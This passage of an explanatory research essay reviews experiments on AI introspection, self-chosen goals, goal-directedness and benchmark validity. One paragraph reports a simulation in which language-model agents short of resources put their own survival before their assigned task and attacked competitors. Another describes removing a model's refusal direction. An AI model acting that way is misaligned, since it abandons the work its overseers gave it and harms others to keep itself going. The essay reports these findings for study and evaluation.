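Many of the successful replies also contain details that nobody can check. In one, after an injection of "constellations", the model wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper were "appearing vividly in my processing". The experiment supports the claim that the model detected something related to constellations, but not that anything appeared "vividly".

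Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to how introspection might be used in practice. He showed the model a sentence, forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it replied that the word was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread before the forced reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason, much as people did in the stockings study. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the reply, had much less effect. So the model's answer apparently depended on what its network had represented earlier, as well as on the text.

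### Trying it on other models

Outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude because they don't have access to its network, but they can repeat the experiment on models whose networks are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest such models, from the Qwen and Llama families.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
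| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look, because a model with a true rate of 5 per cent would still produce no false alarms in 30 trials about a fifth of the time.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect their wrong answers to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who correctly sense that something has happened but make up an explanation of what it was. Even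 the models' correct answers may not come from introspection, because injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to output "bread" anyway.

Qwen also answered some absurd questions during injections. At one setting, it reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about an injection in itself, so the effect didn't vanish at that setting. At many other layers, though, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Because the injection itself can produce false statements on unrelated subjects, a zero false-alarm rate in trials without an injection makes a yes look more trustworthy than it is.

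In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce these reports. In Google's Gemma 3, they found one group of internal features that responds to injections and can suppress another group, which produces the default answer "no". Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept depend on largely separate mechanisms in different layers, which is consistent with the apple results.

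The ability also seems to come from later training. Gemma's base model reported a thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one, so its reports did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. In another model, whose training stages are all public, false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Chatbots also learn during training to refuse some requests, and perhaps to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A yes from the altered model still has a likelihood ratio of about 9. For a no, the ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.39, so the altered model's denials are much more informative. An ordinary chatbot's denial that it has internal states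 may therefore reflect its training more than its actual states.

The wording of the prompt also matters, and its effect varies between models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document explaining introspection helped one Qwen model but cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

### Detecting what, exactly?

Singh and colleagues accept that an injection creates an internal fact that isn't in the prompt. They object that, in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model could therefore score perfectly by detecting only that something is unusual, while its reports sounded as if it had detected that someone altered its activations.

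Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell altered activations from a manipulated prompt. In what they call a gaslight condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and wants to relate everything to it, but nobody alters the activations. A Llama and a Qwen model that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported an injected thought in this condition. When the models then had to choose between no intervention, a manipulated prompt and altered activations, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

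This is strong evidence that these models weren't detecting injections specifically, though Claude might do better. It is weaker evidence that the models have no access to their own states because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Someone with a fever, for example, can tell that she is ill without knowing whether a virus or spoiled food caused it.

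They would also deny that passing the harder test proves introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became large enough. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, like the warning light on a car's dashboard. But most people wouldn't say the car is introspecting. To distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring, researchers would need to study how the network produces the report, as Macar and colleagues have begun to do.

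Some experiments fail at an earlier stage because the answers can be worked out from the input. Ji-An and colleagues divided sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the words did at least as well as the models, so success on this task doesn't show that a model is reading its own activations. When they used randomly shuffled labels to define the groups, so that the groups no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

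### Predicting your own behaviour

Before concept injection experiments, the best-known evidence for introspection came from asking models to predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its responses in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of its reply to a prompt. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, and they concluded that it had privileged access to information about itself.

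Later researchers have questioned what that result means. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself better than other models can simply because no other model is as similar to it. If I can guess my sister's order in a restaurant better than a stranger can, it may be because we like the same food.

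Their own experiment controlled for similarity. They measured which of two sentences a model preferred in two ways. The direct way was to compare the probabilities that the network assigned to them:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other was to ask the model which sentence was better English. If the model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one that differed only in the random numbers its training started from.

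They tested 21 models and found no such advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word. The models often answered correctly, so they had understood the question. But their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25 for grammar.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion rests on null results, and Song, Mahowald and Hu concede that larger, closed models might do better. A null result is more convincing if the same test can find introspection where it is known to exist. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) includes such a check for injection experiments, using a model trained to detect injections, which it does almost perfectly.

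The positive and negative results are easier to reconcile once we compare the designs.

| Experiment | What the model reports | How researchers know the truth | Training for the task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | What it would answer | They ask it | Yes | Another model trained on the same facts |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Which words it prefers | They read its probabilities | No | Nearly identical models |
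| Song and colleagues | Its temperature | They set it | No | Other models reading the same sentence |
| Lindsey | Whether it has an injected thought | They inject it | No | Trials without an injection |

These results don't contradict each other. A model could predict its behaviour by working out what it would do, without monitoring its internal states, and still be unable to detect an injected activation. It could also detect an unusual activation without being able to access the probabilities underlying its grammatical judgements.

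Training may be able to give models access to their internal states that they don't otherwise have. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights, for example giving one feature of a flat twice as much weight as another. The model could then report the weights with some accuracy without seeing its own choices. Singh and colleagues describe the controls as strong but note that the model may have been recalling a stored fact about itself rather than observing itself as it chose. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which also trains models to report internal signals, leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

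### Metacognition without the prose

An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties when testing whether a system understands its own limits by ignoring what the system says about its inner life. Burnell and colleagues count three things as metacognition: what a system knows about its own thinking, how well it monitors that thinking and how well it controls it. For them, monitoring includes estimating the chance that an answer is right and noticing errors, and control includes changing strategy to correct those errors, all of which show up in behaviour.

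The simplest test is to have the model state its confidence in each answer, then compare those confidences with the results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

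Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, then hand their 20 least confident answers to a person.

| Confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Right among the 80 it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | Perfectly | 0.5 | 80%, on average |
| 90% on 80 answers (72 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | Perfectly | 0.75 | 90% |
| 99% on right answers, 95% on wrong ones | No, far too confident | 1 | 100% |

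The first system is perfectly calibrated, which it can achieve by giving its average score as its confidence in every answer. But that confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so it can only choose at random which to hand over. The third system is badly overconfident, yet it is the best of the three at choosing when to ask for help. Evaluators therefore need to report both calibration and how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

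Skipping questions can test the same ability without asking for a number. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and a skipped question scores nothing. If p is the probability of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

p − c × (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of three, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. An evaluator can raise the penalty and check whether the system skips more questions, and whether the extra ones are those it would probably have got wrong. A system that skips the same questions whatever the penalty may only have learned to be cautious about certain topics.

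For years, models have shown some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Lindsey cites work on large models whose probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the answer options were in the right format, and on models that learned to decline questions they couldn't answer. But this ability doesn't require introspection. In one model, the mechanism that registers whether the model knows about a person or thing appears to be separate from the mechanism that retrieves the facts.

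A model can recognise that a question is hard without any access to its own internal states, for example by noticing that the topic is obscure. To test whether it has such access, an evaluator could have a second model predict, from the questions alone, which ones the first will get right. The first model's predictions about itself would have to be more accurate than the second model's.

Psychologists have also argued about whether monkeys can monitor their own memory. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a good reward or decline it for a smaller but certain one. They did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they couldn't refuse, and Hampton concluded that they knew when they remembered. The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied that such behaviour doesn't require an animal to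 have thoughts about its own mind. Singh and colleagues think progress on this question depended on combining behaviour with evidence from the brain, and they expect the same to be true of models, whose internal workings are much easier to record.

An evaluator often doesn't need to settle whether a system represents its own uncertainty. If the system reliably passes difficult tax returns to an accountant and gets the rest right, its clients benefit either way. But when a system reports why it did something or what it wants, there may be no list of right answers to check the report against, so the evaluator needs other evidence that the report depends on the state it describes.

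## Does choosing its own goals mark out a general intelligence?

The top level of the invented ladder requires a system to set its own goals. A chatbot that writes "I'd like to explore prime numbers next" may seem to have reached it, but people use "setting a goal" for at least four different things:

- naming a goal when someone asks for one
- choosing subgoals for a task that somebody else set, such as finding a venue in order to hold a conference
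- choosing what to practise, as a pianist picks tonight's scales
- holding an aim that nobody supplied for the occasion, and acting on it

A program that picks "learn Welsh" at random from a list can name a goal, but it will never learn any Welsh. A language model can write goals that aren't on any list, but by the argument from simulation, it could do so whether or not those goals affect what it does afterwards.

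Choosing subgoals is a real ability, and ordinary software has some of it. A route planner picks a subgoal when it sends a driver to a ferry port. The harder cases are choosing what to practise and having a goal that nobody supplied.

### Agents that choose what to practise

Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", if it generates and pursues its own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a description together with a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm at a table of blocks, the description might be a position for the red block, and the function might measure how far the block is from there. The agent then repeats a loop:

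1. Observe the current situation.
2. Sample a goal from the goal space, the set of goals it can represent.
3. Act to reach that goal.
4. Score the attempt with the goal's success test.
5. Learn from the score.

The arm can also learn from failures. If it tries to push the block left but knocks it right, it can store the attempt as a successful example of moving a block right.

The agent can sample goals at random, but it learns faster with a better rule. One rule in the survey gives each goal this value:

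value = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

Learning progress is the recent change in the success rate. Suppose the arm's success at stacking two blocks has risen from 30 to 50 per cent. The value of that goal is the current failure rate times the learning progress, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the arm should keep practising. Touching a block, where success has risen from 98 to 99 per cent, has a value of 0.0001. Guessing a coin toss has a value of zero because the success rate stays at 50 per cent. A rule that favoured goals of medium difficulty would make the arm keep guessing coin tosses.

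*MAGELLAN* (2025) applies this idea to a language-model agent that learns to predict its own progress, even on goals it has never tried. The agent mastered every goal in its test environment, whereas earlier methods failed unless experts gave them a lot of extra knowledge.

Designers still make many of the choices. They defined the goal space and the success test in advance for most agents in the survey. A robot arm, for example, can choose any position for a block but cannot choose to do anything else. Agents that learn their goal space mostly sample goals similar to those they have already met. One exception, IMAGINE, recombines the words of familiar goals into new ones.

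Whether a program counts as autotelic, meaning that it chooses its own goals, can depend on what we count as part of the agent. At the start of each training episode, Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, selects a number that sets how much weight it gives to external rewards and to its built-in rewards for exploring. Its makers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the part that selects the number as part of the agent. The program is the same either way, so an evaluator who assigned it a level for being autotelic would be basing that level on where someone drew the agent's boundary.

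*Voyager* (2023) replaced the engineer's list of goals with GPT-4. Its agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. GPT-4 proposes tasks that suit the agent's surroundings and possessions. The system then writes code to carry out each task, checks the result and saves successful code in a skill library. But *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later project based on *Voyager*, notes that the prompt for suggesting tasks focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond, so GPT-4 chose the individual tasks within a direction set by the designers.

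*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a more recent agent that acts in 3D virtual worlds. Models do more of the designer's work here, because the system can create tasks automatically and a reward model based on Google's Gemini scores the agent's attempts. The agent then trains on its own scored experience. The paper suggests that such an agent could invent and learn new tasks endlessly. That depends heavily on the reward model, because if it scores failed attempts as successes, the agent will learn to repeat them.

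### Agents with nothing to do

One could test whether a model has aims of its own by leaving it without a task and watching what it does. Szeider (2025) did this with six models in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running each three times. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and only when the model wrote first. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final response in one cycle became its input for the next.

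Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies and proposed a route-finding method that marks bad paths with a "negative pheromone". It wrote a simulation it couldn't run, then found four bugs by working through the code. In another run, Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it read its own notes, and explained that it had felt a pull to "re-ground" itself in its core identity. The transcript is enough to show that the prediction failed, but not to verify the explanation.

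The models probably differ. If each run fell into one of the three patterns at random, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that three or more of the six models would each repeat a single pattern in all their runs. But Szeider set the temperature at or near zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, so the consistency is weaker evidence of a stable tendency in each model than it seems.

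Szeider does not claim that the models are conscious or self-aware, and thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for their behaviour. When he asked the models to rate the same 18 records for signs of experience on a ten-point scale, the scores for a single record could range from 1 to 9, depending on the model.

The prompt also steered the model towards exploring. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. A model that started exploring was therefore following instructions, and doing nothing would arguably have shown more independence.

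Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small Qwen model tools for reading and writing files and let it set its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged it to. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one again. Larger models would probably do better, and Nachkov and colleagues expect that training could fix much of this.

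In one game, people chose goals differently from language models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people who played apprentice alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test followed, but nobody earned anything extra for learning the recipes. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept brewing one potion they had solved or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike.

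This is good evidence against using these models to stand in for human curiosity, but weaker evidence that they lack intelligence, because brewing the same potion 100 times is sensible if the only goal is to succeed.

### Whether behaviour follows the goal

A goal should make a difference to what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this by asking how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is pursuing the goal. In simplified form, their measure is:

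MEG = average of [log P(action, if pursuing the goal) − log P(action, if choosing at random)]

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) uses a prediction that allows for any level of competence and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the system. When there are several decisions in a row, it adds up the differences.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

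MEG is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so we can read it as a measure of evidence. Each move by the 80 per cent mouse multiplies the odds that it is seeking cheese rather than wandering by about 1.2 on average. After 20 moves, the odds have typically grown about 47-fold. If a mouse printed "I want cheese" and then wandered, the odds would barely change.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target area, even the best possible agent scored lower for reaching it, because success at an easy goal is weak evidence that the agent was trying. The measure is also useful only when applied to the right outcomes. A system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness towards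 its own text would reveal very little.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score does depend on which outcomes the researcher considers. But the claim is still testable if the researcher names those outcomes beforehand, because their prediction of what the system will do next can turn out to be wrong.

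A low score could also mean that the system is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only job, then used the result to calculate how tall its towers should be. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16 cm. Its GD is 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random towers that it was capable of.

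Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before and all the tasks involved blocks, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the gap between what Gemini wrote and what it did is a good reason to use the method.

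These tests gave the models their goal. A researcher could look for a goal that nobody supplied by using another version of MEG, which searches a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. That goal would also have to predict new behaviour, because a wide enough search will find a goal that fits almost anything.

### Whether the goals are any good

A goal may not be worth pursuing even if a system really pursues it. Research ideas are a useful test, because experts can judge them on paper and again after someone has carried them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a Stanford group had experts compare a language model's ideas with those of researchers in the same field. The experts, who didn't know the source of each idea, rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible.

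The group then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study, randomly assigning them within each researcher's preferred topics (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
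|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which is strong evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects that lead could be chance, so it is weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse in the end.

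The ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a program that automatically turns models' research ideas into experiments. For one kind of problem, it could run over 90 per cent of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models. This makes ideas much easier to test, but an idea that can be run as an experiment may still not work.

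### Outputs that the designers cannot explain

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to *originate* anything". In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci based a test on her remark. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat and its designer cannot explain how it did so (*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, 2025). *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller version, in which neither the designer nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can explain the output by appealing to the machine's architecture, knowledge and core functions. A machine that passed would seem to have come up with something of its own, perhaps a goal.

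One objection is that this test measures the designer's ignorance. If she forgets how her program works, the program comes closer to passing without having changed. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model produces a particular sentence, so even a dull sentence might pass. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) noted that generative models are closer to passing because no expert stands behind their output. Better tools for inspecting networks would then make the same sentence fail.

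*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could explain its output given enough time. The result therefore depends on how long the designer has. In Riedl's replacement, a judge asks for a type of work that meets certain conditions, such as a ghost story set on a submarine in which nobody dies. This test is much easier to run, but the judge now chooses the goal.

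*Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) gives a better condition: the system must be able to produce something new and valuable again, and not by chance. An evaluator could apply this to goals by counting how many of a system's next 50 ideas are worth pursuing, without considering whether anyone can explain the best one.

### Is open-ended goal setting essential?

Some researchers think a system will always be limited unless it sets its own goals. Colas and colleagues describe the view that only such "autotelic" agents can build up an open-ended range of skills, as children do. No designer can list everything worth learning in advance, so the agent has to find some of it for itself.

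*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness by novelty and learnability. Roughly, a system is open-ended if its output keeps surprising an observer, but studying the earlier output helps her make sense of what comes later. Television static isn't open-ended because she can't learn anything from it, even though it is always new. Nor is a textbook, since she can learn from it but will soon reach the end of its material.

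The paper's title refers to superhuman intelligence, and its argument is more convincing for that than for human-level intelligence. A system meant to go beyond everything people know cannot always wait for people to pose the next question. A human-level system often can, because human employees do. An accountant who has never chosen a project but can learn any job her firm gives her is still generally intelligent.

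The argument is also partly about how to build a general intelligence. Choosing its own exercises may be the best way for a machine to become general, but a machine that became general another way would be just as capable. The AAI scale has a similar problem because it requires self-improvement.

I would not drop goals from the definition altogether, one might say on behalf of the autotelic view, because unfamiliar work constantly requires them.

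A new call-centre worker who keeps mishandling refunds has to notice the problem and decide to practise them. A machine that couldn't choose subgoals or find its own weaknesses would fail at many jobs, so a test of generality should include both abilities. The case for also requiring the machine to have aims that nobody gave it is much weaker.

*OpenLife* (2026) calls today's agents sophisticated automation, on the grounds that real autonomy would require standards that arise from an agent's need to keep itself going. That may be a good account of autonomy, but it also seems a good reason to grade autonomy separately from ability, as Google DeepMind's levels do.

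It is also hard to define an aim that nobody supplied. Nachkov and colleagues write that "there is no absolute open-endedness", since every system's architecture and environment limit it. People get many of their aims from evolution and their parents. In practice, testers can check only whether someone specified the aim for the occasion.

### Checks that are harder to simulate

Suppose an agent with no task says it wants to find the mistakes in a public map of bus stops. An evaluator could first check whether the aim persists by starting new sessions over several weeks, without mentioning the map, and offering the agent other things to do. She should count the new mistakes it finds rather than the sessions it spends on the map, because it might return for other reasons. A note in its memory to "continue with bus stops" would make returning easy, and Nachkov's agent returned to the same tasks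 because it had forgotten finishing them.

She could then make the project expensive by giving the agent a fixed budget, charging more for each bus stop it checks than for the last, and offering other projects it could spend the money on. Psychologists do something similar with progressive ratio tasks, in which each further reward of the same size takes more work, to see how long a person continues. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence when they knocked down a model's partly built tower and watched whether the model rebuilt it. Persistence alone can mislead here too, because models sometimes get stuck repeating an action, which can look like dedication.

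*OpenLife* cites a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival before their assigned task, and even attacked competitors. Because the agents gave up their task to survive, this is better evidence that they had an aim they weren't given than a written wish to survive would be. It is still not conclusive, since the models may be imitating the many characters in human writing who do the same when food runs out. The agents' behaviour also shows why such tests should be run in a closed environment.

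Finally, the evaluator could change the facts. When a rat has learned to press a lever for food, psychologists can make the food unappealing and see whether the rat presses less. If it doesn't, the pressing was probably a habit. Similarly, the agent should stop if the bus company publishes a fully corrected map, but carry on if the company only changes the map's colours. Suppose the evaluator makes 20 such changes, ten of which make the project pointless. An agent that never stops would get ten right, as would one that stops after every change. An agent that decided by coin toss would get 16 or more right only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

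An agent could pass all of this with an aim that came from its prompt, so she should also repeat the experiment with a reworded prompt. If the agent starts working on the map only when the prompt includes an instruction to explore public data, most of the aim came from the prompt.

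## When does a test measure the ability it names?

Testing what a system does is better than asking it to describe itself only if the test measures the right thing. An evaluator who runs the bus-stop experiment might count how many of her 20 changes the agent responded to sensibly, but that count may not measure whether the agent has goals of its own. The agent might do badly because it couldn't read the map's file format, or do well because its training data contained a similar exercise. The same doubt applies to tests that use planted errors, penalties for wrong answers or unfamiliar jobs.

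### Tests without a clear target

It is unclear what many tests of language models are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how designers choose and justify their benchmarks. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A small GPT model filtered out the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts then answered a set of questions about each one.

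| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions counted in the first figure, 47.8 per cent were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. A contested definition isn't a mistake in itself. Reasoning, for example, has no agreed definition, so a designer has to choose one. This becomes a problem when readers see "reasoning" in the title and assume the designer meant what they mean by it.

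These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, the two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But 16 per cent is so low that a few disagreements wouldn't change the conclusion about statistics.

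Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, including its parts and its limits.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused questions.
5. Check whether questions have leaked into training data, and hold some back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
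8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

A test score can depend on abilities other than the one being tested. A model can fail a school maths problem in GSM8K because it misread the question, reasoned badly or multiplied wrongly. A designer who wants to test only reasoning can let the model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and have software calculate the result. Questions borrowed from human exams can also test too narrow a range of an ability. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers.

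Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, trace many of these problems to a missing step. Researchers tend to go straight from a vague idea to a test, without first turning the idea into a precise concept. They distinguish four levels, which for reflection might look like this:

- **Background concept:** everything people mean by "reflection"
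- **Systematised concept:** correcting more of one's own mistakes than one would with the same amount of computation but no reflection
- **Measurement instrument:** 1,000 maths problems, with a rule for scoring corrections
- **Measurements:** the result on each problem

Separating the levels helps people find out what they disagree about. If someone complains that all the problems are mathematical, she is objecting to the instrument, and a wider set of problems might satisfy her. No set of problems will satisfy someone who thinks reflection requires conscious awareness, because that is an objection to the concept.

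### From a score to a claim

A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made this point in 1955, when they wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build a framework for AI on this idea. They ask five questions about a claim and the evidence for it:

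- **Content validity:** does the test cover everything relevant?
- **Criterion validity:** does the score match or predict some trusted outside measure?
- **Construct validity:** does the score reflect the intended ability and not a different one?
- **External validity:** would the result hold in other settings?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people act on the score?

The main example is GPQA, a set of advanced science questions on which Astra scored 96.0 per cent. Someone might use that score to support three claims, each broader than the last.

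The narrowest claim is that Astra can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score measures this almost directly. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. We would still want to know whether the questions missed any important topics, and whether Astra would do as well on questions from another source.

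A broader claim is that Astra can answer advanced scientific questions in general, including ones that aren't multiple choice. Supporting this claim requires criterion validity, which GPQA would have if its scores predicted results in real graduate exams. We could then rely on the scores without deciding what ability they reflect. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of criterion validity in the original GPQA paper.

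The broadest claim is that Astra has a general ability to reason. Supporting it requires showing that the questions test reasoning rather than remembered facts. GPQA tries to show this with results from non-experts, who did badly even though they could search the web. But a model that has learned far more chemistry than anyone could look up in the time allowed might do well without reasoning much.

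The score is the same in all three cases, but it is weaker evidence for broader claims. A system that couldn't answer such questions would almost never score 96 per cent, but one with an enormous memory and only modest reasoning ability might.

Turning the framework into a set of grades loses information. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adapts three of the five kinds of validity to sort claims into categories such as "speculative" and "highly plausible". It acknowledges that a positive finding from a somewhat artificial experiment gets the same "speculative" label as a study that found no evidence. A rough likelihood ratio would preserve that difference.

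### Leaked answers and broken questions

For some time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether models could repair software. In each of its 500 problems, a model is given a real bug report and the code from before the repair. The model writes a change, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI made the benchmark by having experts filter an older one, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons set out in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

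One reason was that the tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. A correct fix that used a different name would fail.

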